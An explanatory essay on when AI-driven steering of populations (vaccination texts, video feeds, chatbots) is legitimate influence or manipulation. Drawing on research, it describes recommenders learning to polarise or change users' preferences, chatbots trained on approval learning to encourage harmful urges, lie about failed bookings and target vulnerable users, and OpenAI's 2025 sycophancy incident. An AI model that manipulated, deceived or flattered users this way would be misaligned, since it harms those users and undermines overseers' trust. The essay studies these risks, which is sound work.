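# When AI systems steer how whole populations behave: legitimate influence and manipulation

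## What it means for an AI system to steer a population

AI systems now select much of what people see on a screen, including the next video, the advertisement beside it and sometimes the text message that reminds a patient to take a pill. Many of these systems predict how people will respond. Steering means choosing what to show or offer people because a model predicts that the choice will move their behaviour toward a set goal. The company, agency or person that sets the goal is the operator, and the goal may be to maximise viewing time, sales or the number of people who get a vaccine. Philosophers, legal scholars and regulators disagree about when steering is legitimate influence and when it is manipulation, meaning influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that seems to wrong its target.

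### Steering and other kinds of influence

Predicting how people will behave does not by itself steer them. A pharmacy chain that forecasts demand for flu shots in each county and orders doses to match has done nothing to change its customers' behaviour. It begins to steer them when it uses a forecast to pick the text message most likely to bring a customer in.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets them weigh those reasons themselves. Coercion uses force or threats, while incentives change the benefits and drawbacks of an option. American efforts to raise COVID-19 vaccination drew on all of these. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes mandates that worked but were often unpopular, cash rewards that had no measurable effect, and a White House program of free rides to vaccination sites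 whose effect nobody evaluated.

An act counts as steering because of the operator's reason for choosing it, so a system can steer with an accurate fact, a discount or an intriguing picture, whichever scores best. Calling something steering is therefore not in itself a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, then discusses whether every influence between those two counts as manipulation. A lot of steering falls between them.

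A nudge is a change in how options appear that predictably alters choices without removing any option or making it much more costly. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the concept, intended nudges to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager nudges by putting the healthier food at eye level, and a surgeon nudges by telling a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die. The way options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if a person does nothing, is called choice architecture. Some arrangement is unavoidable, since something has to sit at eye level, but defenders and critics of nudging disagree about how far this justifies it. Steering requires a model and a measured goal, whereas a cafeteria manager can nudge on a hunch.

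### One algorithm, two goals

In autumn 2020, behavioural scientists tested 22 text messages about flu shots on Walmart pharmacy patients, each of whom was randomly assigned to receive one of the messages or none. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) uses the term "megastudy" for this kind of experiment, which tests many treatments at once on one very large sample and measures the same outcome for everybody. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* reports that the messages raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points over three months, a relative increase of 6.8%. The most effective message told patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you", and the researchers recommended it for widespread use.

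People ran that test, read the results and picked the winner. For future trials, Duckworth and Milkman proposed adaptive assignment, which sends promising messages to more participants while the trial is still running. An algorithm called a contextual bandit does this continuously. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of them has to find out which pays best while already spending money on them.

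*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a study of messages that encourage exercise, describes one version of the loop. At each step *t*, the algorithm receives the context *X*, which is information about the person, such as how confident they are that they can manage to exercise. It then draws a set of numerical weights, *θ*, from a probability distribution. These weights relate people and messages to results, and the algorithm uses them to choose the type of message, *A*, with the highest predicted reward. After sending the message, it records the actual reward, *R*, adds (*X*, *A*, *R*) to its data and updates the distribution. Because the draw is random, the algorithm sometimes chooses a type of message it has little data about, which engineers call exploration.

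Suppose message A has brought in 40 of its first 1,000 recipients and message B has brought in 60 of its first 1,000. The algorithm will now send mostly B and occasionally A. If age is part of the context and A turns out to do better among people over 65, the algorithm will start sending them A.

The loop runs the same way whatever the reward measures. Microsoft offered such an algorithm to other businesses as a service called Personalizer, which it scheduled for retirement on 1 October 2026. Microsoft advertised that customers needed no expertise in machine learning. Customers defined the reward, a score from 0 to 1, to suit their own goals. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* suggests using the service to raise clicks, select videos for a playlist, decide which discounts to offer, and choose which wellness tip to send by text message to "maximize positive behavior change".

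*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this approach in 60 people with diabetes, who received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For the 29 patients in the treatment group, Personalizer used the share of doses taken each day as its reward and chose the features of the next day's text message, such as a hopeful or worrying tone or a mention of loved ones. After statistical adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The control group got no such messages, so the trial cannot show whether tailored messages worked better than a plain daily reminder would have.

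In entertainment, the loop is run by a recommender system, software that selects and ranks content or products for each user. Most recommender systems on social media are built to increase engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a platform may care about revenue or about happy users who come back, but it has no good way to connect those aims to the choice of one post for one person at one moment, whereas engagement can guide every such choice. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them. The site filled with misleading cover pictures, so YouTube switched to expected watch time, where a video abandoned after a minute counts as one minute.

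YouTube also lets creators run a small version of the experiment. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator uploads up to three titles or thumbnails, YouTube shows different ones to different viewers for up to two weeks, and then everyone sees the version with the highest watch time. YouTube says it uses watch time rather than clicks because a good title keeps people from wasting time on the wrong video.

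Put side by side, the two uses look like this:

| | Vaccination case | Video-feed case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A public health agency working through pharmacies | A company with a video app |
| What the algorithm chooses | The wording and timing of text messages | The next video, with its title and picture |
| Data about each person | Age, past vaccinations, response to earlier messages | Viewing history, device, time of day |
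| Reward | 1 for a flu shot, 0 for none | Minutes watched |

Both cases are simplified. Researchers in the large pharmacy trials assigned messages in fixed proportions and looked for the most effective ones afterwards, so a bandit that promotes flu shots to millions goes slightly beyond what Walmart's patients experienced. Real feeds mix several aims. According to a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares the feeds of five platforms, YouTube's target is "valued watchtime", a prediction of viewing time combined with a judgement of how much the user will value the video. The cases also differ in pace, since a flu shot happens once a year and a feed collects new data every few seconds.

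Still, many people will feel more comfortable with the vaccination case. The reason must be the goal, how the messages affect people's thinking, what people have agreed to, or who runs the system, because the algorithm cannot explain the difference.

### What AI adds to advertising and public campaigns

People worried about mass influence long before AI. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described advertising in 1958 as "the manipulation of consumer desire", and philosophers have argued ever since about whether advertisers have that much power. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar define Automated Influence as the use of AI to collect, combine and analyse people's data and to deliver "targeted interventions based on this analysis", with the intention of shaping behaviour "for exogenous or endogenous ends". Exogenous ends are someone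 else's interests, and endogenous ends are the user's own. An operator typically pursues both, as when a feed entertains viewers in order to show them more advertisements.

The definition only partly overlaps with steering. YouTube's title test picks one winning title for all viewers, which is steering but hardly targeted. Most of what is new falls within the overlap, most obviously personalisation. An operator can in principle address "an audience of one". Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of doing so. Matching means picking the people worth approaching, by separating the persuadable from those who would buy anyway, those who never will and those whom an approach would put off. Tailoring means varying the pitch according to what seems to work on a given person. Benn and Lazar found little public information on how common tailoring to individual psychology is, but testing messages on groups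 and keeping the most effective one for each is ordinary practice.

A traditional campaign tests its slogans before choosing one to run, whereas a bandit algorithm keeps testing for as long as it runs, so everyone who receives its messages is also a subject in an experiment. In the diabetes trial, the algorithm at first favoured messages about the dangers of skipping pills, then moved toward neutral and encouraging ones as the data came in, without a researcher ordering the change.

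Small effects on individuals can add up to large ones across a population. Milkman and colleagues followed more than 3.66 million patients of the CVS pharmacy chain, most of whom got text reminders about a COVID-19 booster. The reminders raised uptake within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points. For almost every patient the reminder made no difference, but at that rate a million reminders produce about 10,500 extra boosters. The reminders also raised flu vaccination by 0.34 percentage points, although they didn't mention flu.

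AI also removes the person who used to choose each message and, increasingly, the person who wrote it. In the diabetes trial, people wrote all 128 texts and the algorithm only selected among them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used AI to write the text. They collected pairs of past Facebook advertisements that differed only in their text, trained a scoring model to tell which text had drawn more clicks per view, and then trained a language model to write text that scored well. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had this model got a click rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers could still edit or ignore the suggestions, and they had to select which versions to use, up to five. Meta's delivery system then favoured whichever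 of those performed best. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

An operator may therefore know that a message works without knowing why. Neither experts nor lay people predicted that "waiting for you" would win the Walmart trial, and both groups wrongly expected free rides to beat the other reminders at CVS. A bandit algorithm can choose messages using only their scores, whereas in older campaigns somebody had a theory of why the slogan would persuade, which a critic could examine.

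### Two questions in the word "legitimate"

When people ask whether steering is legitimate, they may be asking whether an act of influence is permissible, meaning that it does not wrong the person influenced. They may also be asking whether the operator has the right to exercise this much power over a population.

Explanations of how influence could wrong someone usually appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their life by their own reasons and values. Benn and Lazar use a narrower notion, "decision-making power", roughly the ability to choose among one's options, given one's beliefs, in ways that advance one's goals. A viewer who meant to sleep at eleven and is still watching at one may have lost some of this power. The flu message is harder to judge. A vaccine really was waiting at the pharmacy, but Duckworth and Milkman report follow-up experiments in which the phrase worked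 partly by conveying a sense of exclusivity, and any customer can get a flu shot. Whether such a small gap between the impression and the facts wrongs anyone depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have not settled.

Whether an organization should have the power to steer a population is a separate question from whether a particular use of that power wrongs anyone. Suppose the video company sent each of its users one true, useful reminder about flu shots. It would be hard to name a person it had wronged. Yet a company able to raise a country's vaccination rate at will could presumably change other behavior too, and nobody appointed it to do so. Now suppose a health ministry, acting within powers granted by an elected parliament, ran a bandit algorithm that settled on a false warning about shortages because the warning filled the clinics. The ministry would have the right to promote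 vaccination, but it would still have wronged the people it deceived.

Benn and Lazar make a closely related distinction between interactional objections, which concern what one party does to another, and structural objections, which concern the social arrangements that millions of such interactions produce. They think public criticism has focused too much on interactional objections, and they trace the deeper problem to a "crisis of legitimacy" in who holds power.

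There are four competing views about when steering is acceptable. The first is that steering is acceptable when it makes the people it influences better off. The second is that acceptability depends on the method, and that steering is wrong when it gets around people's reasoning. The third is that steering is acceptable if people have genuinely agreed to it and manipulative otherwise. The fourth is that steering a whole population is a form of power, which an operator may exercise only with public authority.

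## How optimising an outcome leads a system to change people

A system can end up changing people even if its operator never asked for that. Training on people's reactions tends to favour any way of treating them that makes them easier to predict or please, whether or not anyone knew about it. All four views of acceptable steering therefore have to cover influence that no person chose.

### Predicting people and moving them

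A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this effect performativity. If a platform displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may choose that road and fill it.

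Their survey sets out a framework for such cases. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a predictive model, and let *D*(*θ*) stand for the data that the population produces once the operator has put that model into use. Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the model's expected loss, meaning its average error, on data *D*. Ordinary machine learning treats *D* as fixed. Here the model will face a population that it has itself altered, so the quantity to minimise is the performative risk, PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). Suppose the operator currently runs a model *φ* and is thinking of replacing it with *θ*. Then:

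PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + ( Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) )

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The part in parentheses is how much the loss changes because the new model changes people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing that part steering. They use the word for shifts that nobody predicted as well as for deliberate choices of what will move people.

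*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies a case simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a video service forecasts the share of its viewers who will watch the football highlights, and displays the highlights more prominently when the forecast is higher. Left to themselves, 60% of viewers would watch. The share who actually watch is the average of the forecast and this natural rate, or 0.5 × forecast + 0.5 × 0.6. The service scores its forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and each viewer's outcome, which is 1 if the viewer watched and 0 if not.

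A forecast of 0.6 comes true exactly. The error is 0.16 for each viewer who watches and 0.36 for each who doesn't, which averages 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the share who watch to 80%. The error is then 0 for those viewers and 1 for the other 20%, which averages 0.20. The exaggerated forecast scores better, and the formula shows where the gain comes from:

| Forecast | Loss on viewers as they were | Change from moving viewers | Performative risk |
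|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The second forecast is much worse when judged on the original viewers. It scores better overall because people who nearly all do the same thing are easier to predict. Tsoy and colleagues show that the expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true share, plus the share multiplied by one minus the share. This product is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is right, and it is largest when a population splits evenly. Forecasting 1 produces a squared gap of 0.04 but cuts the uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.

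The size of the effect depends on how strongly people follow the forecast. If the forecast's weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the best forecast is 0.675 and the share who watch rises only to about 62%. But where people react against a forecast, as drivers do, an operator who ignores the reaction may shift people more than one who allows for it.

An operator who only fitted the latest data would stay at 0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this forecast performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the population it produces. Data collected under it would give the operator no reason to change it, and they compare such points to echo chambers. The service can discover that a forecast of 1 scores better only by modelling how viewers respond or by running experiments. A bandit algorithm's exploration, which helps it learn what people like, can also uncover ways to change them. A platform's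 performative power is how much it can change people through its predictions, which is relevant to who should be allowed to steer them.

### When preferences are among the things that change

In the football example only behaviour changes, but what people want can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the system receives a reward. The system aims to collect as much reward as possible over a set number of steps, called the horizon. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn reward, normally assumes that the rule for assigning rewards stays the same.

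Their extension, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), adds a cognitive state, *c*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R_c*, and the system's actions can change *c* along with everything else. The same action may therefore have a very different value to a person next week than it has today, and the designer has to decide which value counts.

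Take Bob, whom a recommender can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when it stops. In his ordinary frame of mind Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once converted, he scores exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose that each step gets its score from Bob as he is at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use this objective implicitly, because every click comes from the user as he is when he clicks. The totals are:

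| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Expose Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best plan is to convert Bob, although he would have hated the idea when he started using the service. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with a single, irreversible change of preferences. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, changing the person becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, because the system loses reward once and gains it at every step afterwards.

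Under one definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects and does not require intention, so it leaves open whether such influence is manipulation.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the numbers are right, the converted Bob really is very satisfied, and perhaps the system has done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues answer that the calculation depends on two contested assumptions, that satisfaction at different times can be added up and that one Bob's +100 is comparable with another Bob's −100. Letting the ordinary Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows doesn't help, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and each could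 keep outdoing the other indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own alternatives also add up scores over time, so their answer has to rely mainly on the doubt about comparing one Bob with another.

They then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana does not want the nudge, but energised Diana wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people who side with the ordinary Bob will side with the energised Diana, or at least hesitate. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards cannot give both verdicts. Whatever makes one influence acceptable and the other not must be something the numbers do not include.

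### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Limiting the system to planning one or two steps ahead, the remedy that Bob's case suggests, can fail. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces later reward. A system that plans one step ahead always picks clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss. A system with a longer horizon serves news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

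A longer horizon lets a system influence people in ways that take many steps, or that reduce its reward at first and increase it later. It also lets delayed harm count against the reward. The first effect favours short horizons and the second favours long ones, so the best length depends on the kind of influence an operator is worried about. No horizon will reveal delayed harm unless the harm eventually reduces the measured reward. If viewers lose sleep but watch just as much, the harm doesn't affect the reward of a system that maximises watch time.

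### Eight candidate objectives

If changing the horizon is not enough, the designer might change whose judgement the score is based on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so, including real-time reward. In one of their test cases, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

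| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converts Bob once the horizon reaches three steps |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even with a one-step horizon |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Makes Derek a poet and keeps him one; would keep a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist from recovering |
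| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Also makes Derek a poet; gives up on helping people do better than their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but only policies that leave their development unaltered are allowed | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry |
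| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer treats as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can turn the person into someone who rejects it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

It is sensible to optimise final reward because people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this approach. Annotators compare finished answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. An answer that flatters the annotator or hides a mistake can then do as well as a good one.

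Initial reward can still lead a system to change people, although it looks safer because a system judged by someone's original preferences seems to gain nothing by altering them. Derek, for example, most wants a life that will change him, so a system that serves his present ambition also turns him into a man who regrets it.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction when judged from every cognitive state the system could bring about in the person. Among the policies that pass this test, the system follows one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better from one of these states without being worse from another.

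The ordinary Bob objects to exposure, so ParetoUD requires the system to leave him alone. For the same reason, the system must leave Diana on her couch, even though she might have welcomed a nudge. ParetoUD does allow influence in some cases. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD lets an assistant raise his target to three by making him more anxious about dehydration. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess. Every version of Charlie may prefer the outcome to inaction, but somebody could still object to frightening him into it.

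Both cautious objectives also depend on a definition of doing nothing, which is awkward for a feed that has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Their examples are also very simple and assume full knowledge of how people change. They are enough to prove that each objective can fail, but not to estimate how often it would.

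### From incentive to behaviour in simulated feeds

An incentive to change people matters in practice only if training leads the system to act on it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users whose tastes shifted according to what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed the whole group's preferences toward the same point. A myopic recommender, which optimised only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

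The researchers scored each recommender by how well its choices would have suited users whose preferences had developed in a way the researchers considered safe. On this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a third recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The third recommender's lead is unsurprising, since the penalty targeted the same kind of shift that the measure detects. The myopic recommender's result is more informative because it fits the argument that a short horizon weakens the incentive to shift preferences without removing it.

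Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show such a strategy in more detail. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and received a reward for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking their own side's articles up to a limit of 75%. The recommender's only data on each user were how many articles from each source it had shown them and how many of those they had clicked, so it had no direct information about anyone's politics.

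With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides reversed. It could not polarise centrists, so it mostly showed them what they had liked from the start. The recommender also used this strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

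Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a total reward similar to the trained recommender's. Polarising users therefore added little reward, yet the recommender learned to do it in repeated training runs. An operator comparing the two systems on clicks alone would have had almost no reason to prefer the harmless one, and no sign that the other was harmful.

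The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on evidence that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan, but simplified it heavily. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will find and use a weakness of this kind if one exists. Only field studies can establish whether real feeds find such weaknesses in real users.

### Chatbots trained on approval

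A chatbot can write anything, so it has many more ways to influence someone than a feed that picks from existing articles. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round the chatbot talked to many users, and training then made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all the test situations before this training. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiments are useful mainly for showing how the process works.

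Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message the user couldn't see. It learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. With users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. Most of this behaviour took only one or two exchanges per conversation, so it did not require a long horizon.

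At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful response could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy-like setting reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% remained gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. The gameable users' profiles made them easy to spot by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, as it does in ordinary personalisation.

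Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little change, and they showed none for the model trained with 2% gameable users.

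As in the feed simulations, the researchers built in the weakness by instructing the simulated users to reward bad responses. They concede that one of their settings is unrealistic and that they ran no experiments with real people. They argue that the results require only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. That assumption seems modest for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is still unclear how strong the effect would be when other training signals counteract it.

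An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 gave some evidence on that point. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

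The update made several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's own account shows that a reward for approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, even when it is only one signal among many. It does not isolate the effect of the ratings or show that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

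OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the new version. In a trial before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. Measuring whether people like a model is a poor way to detect that it has become too good at pleasing them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

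In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is the same remedy as using a longer horizon to reduce clickbait, and it should help wherever people come to regret a flattering answer. But it could also reward a chatbot for changing its users so that they are easier to satisfy, as the recommender did with Bob.

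## The view that steering is permissible when it makes people better off

If people's approval is an unreliable guide to how well a system treats them, an operator might instead try to make their lives go better. The first of the four views holds that steering that achieves this wrongs nobody, provided that people remain free to do something else. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have made the best-known case for this view. They wrote about pension forms and cafeteria counters, but most of their argument also applies to algorithms.

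### Libertarian paternalism

Paternalism means influencing or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) defend a mild form that they call libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because employers and governments deliberately steer people toward choices that will improve their lives, and libertarian because anyone can easily choose otherwise.

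The case for this view begins with evidence that people often choose badly by their own standards. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a study in which employees compared the likely retirement income from three portfolios, without knowing that one was their own and that the others reflected the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Sunstein and Thaler also report that initial enrolment in a retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% when new employees were enrolled unless they declined, instead of being asked to sign up. They think most employees would prefer to be in such a plan if they took the time to think about it and didn't lose the enrolment form.

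Their other main argument is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and customers take more of what comes first. She could try to give them what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would choose independently of it. An employer can't avoid the problem by making everyone tick yes or no, because a forced choice raises enrolment above the opt-in level. Many employees would also rather not have to choose. Legislatures face the same problem. New Jersey's default insurance for drivers was cheaper but didn't include a full right to sue, which drivers could buy for extra. Pennsylvania's default included the full right, which drivers could give up for a lower premium. About 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the right and 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no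 reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things.

Thaler and Sunstein place limits on this power. The influence must aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and avoiding it must take little effort or money, which also helps protect people from planners who are confused or have bad motives. Governments must also follow what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle. In Thaler and Sunstein's version, a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens.

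### Personalised nudges

A defender can argue that AI improves nudging because it can set a different default for each person. In the study of automatic enrolment, the nudge got people into the plan, but most stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of employees hired before the change had chosen. A model with data on each employee's age, pay and debts could start one at 4% and another at 12%, and either employee could change the rate. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein also argues that AI can help people make up for missing information and counteract their own biases, though he expects it to produce new and especially harmful kinds of manipulation too.

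Personalisation delivers this benefit only if the model predicts what is good for each person, but a model trained on behaviour predicts what they will do. In the data, employees who stayed at 3% out of inertia look the same as those who prefer it, so a system that learned from them would keep recommending 3%.

Personalization also makes the publicity principle harder to apply. The whole workforce can see a single default and complain about it, but if every employee gets a different one, nobody can tell from their own screen whether the system is steering older staff into a worse fund. The employer could publish the system's goal and the data it uses, but it may be unable to defend a particular message if it doesn't know why the message works. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that a nudge that satisfies the publicity principle is not necessarily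 acceptable. They add a transparency test, which a publicly defensible policy can still fail if the people being nudged can't see what the nudge is for and how it works.

### Whether influence is unavoidable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample to the argument from inevitability. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crowding as an opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The rival would have been bumped somewhat anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Similarly, some accidental influences always affect people's choices, but that does not by itself entitle anyone to use such influences on purpose.

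The example refutes the step from "some influence is unavoidable" to "this influence is permissible". It is a weaker objection to what the cafeteria director does, because Jones means to harm his rival and could have stood still. Suppose instead that the train lurches, Jones is certain to fall against somebody, and he turns so that he hits a sturdy teenager rather than a frail old man. That bump is deliberate too, but few people would blame him for it. The director is in much the same position once she knows how the order of the food affects her customers. She can shuffle the dishes at random, but she will know that some people eat worse as a result.

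Even critics of nudging accept part of this view. In a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch grant that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. They add that deliberately shaping a choice still imposes one person's will on another, even if chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. Hansen and Jespersen likewise hold that policy-makers who intervene deliberately take on responsibilities they would not otherwise have.

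Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, gives a version of the argument that the subway case doesn't refute. He says it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because even the weather nudges people, but reasonable to object to particular nudges. This version covers only part of what AI systems do. A video app has to put something at the top of the screen, but it could show the newest video from a channel the viewer follows instead of whatever a model predicts will keep that viewer watching. Choice architecture is unavoidable, but steering adds a prediction and a goal, which an operator can do without. The flu messages were more clearly optional, because patients in the control group got no message. A defender of steering therefore has to show that it does people more good than the alternative, and somebody has to judge what counts as good.

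### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people's own judgements can establish whether steering makes them better off. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves".

Sometimes the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This meaning applies to nearly any decision, but Sugden thinks it assumes an "inner rational agent" with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. He finds no adequate psychological basis for such an agent. Choices free of error might also still depend on context. If a customer who reasons perfectly would still take whichever dish comes first, the director can't use what she would choose "without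 error" to decide where to put the cake. In practice, Sugden says, the argument tends to start from the belief that obesity is obviously bad for people and infer that those who are obese must be reasoning badly.

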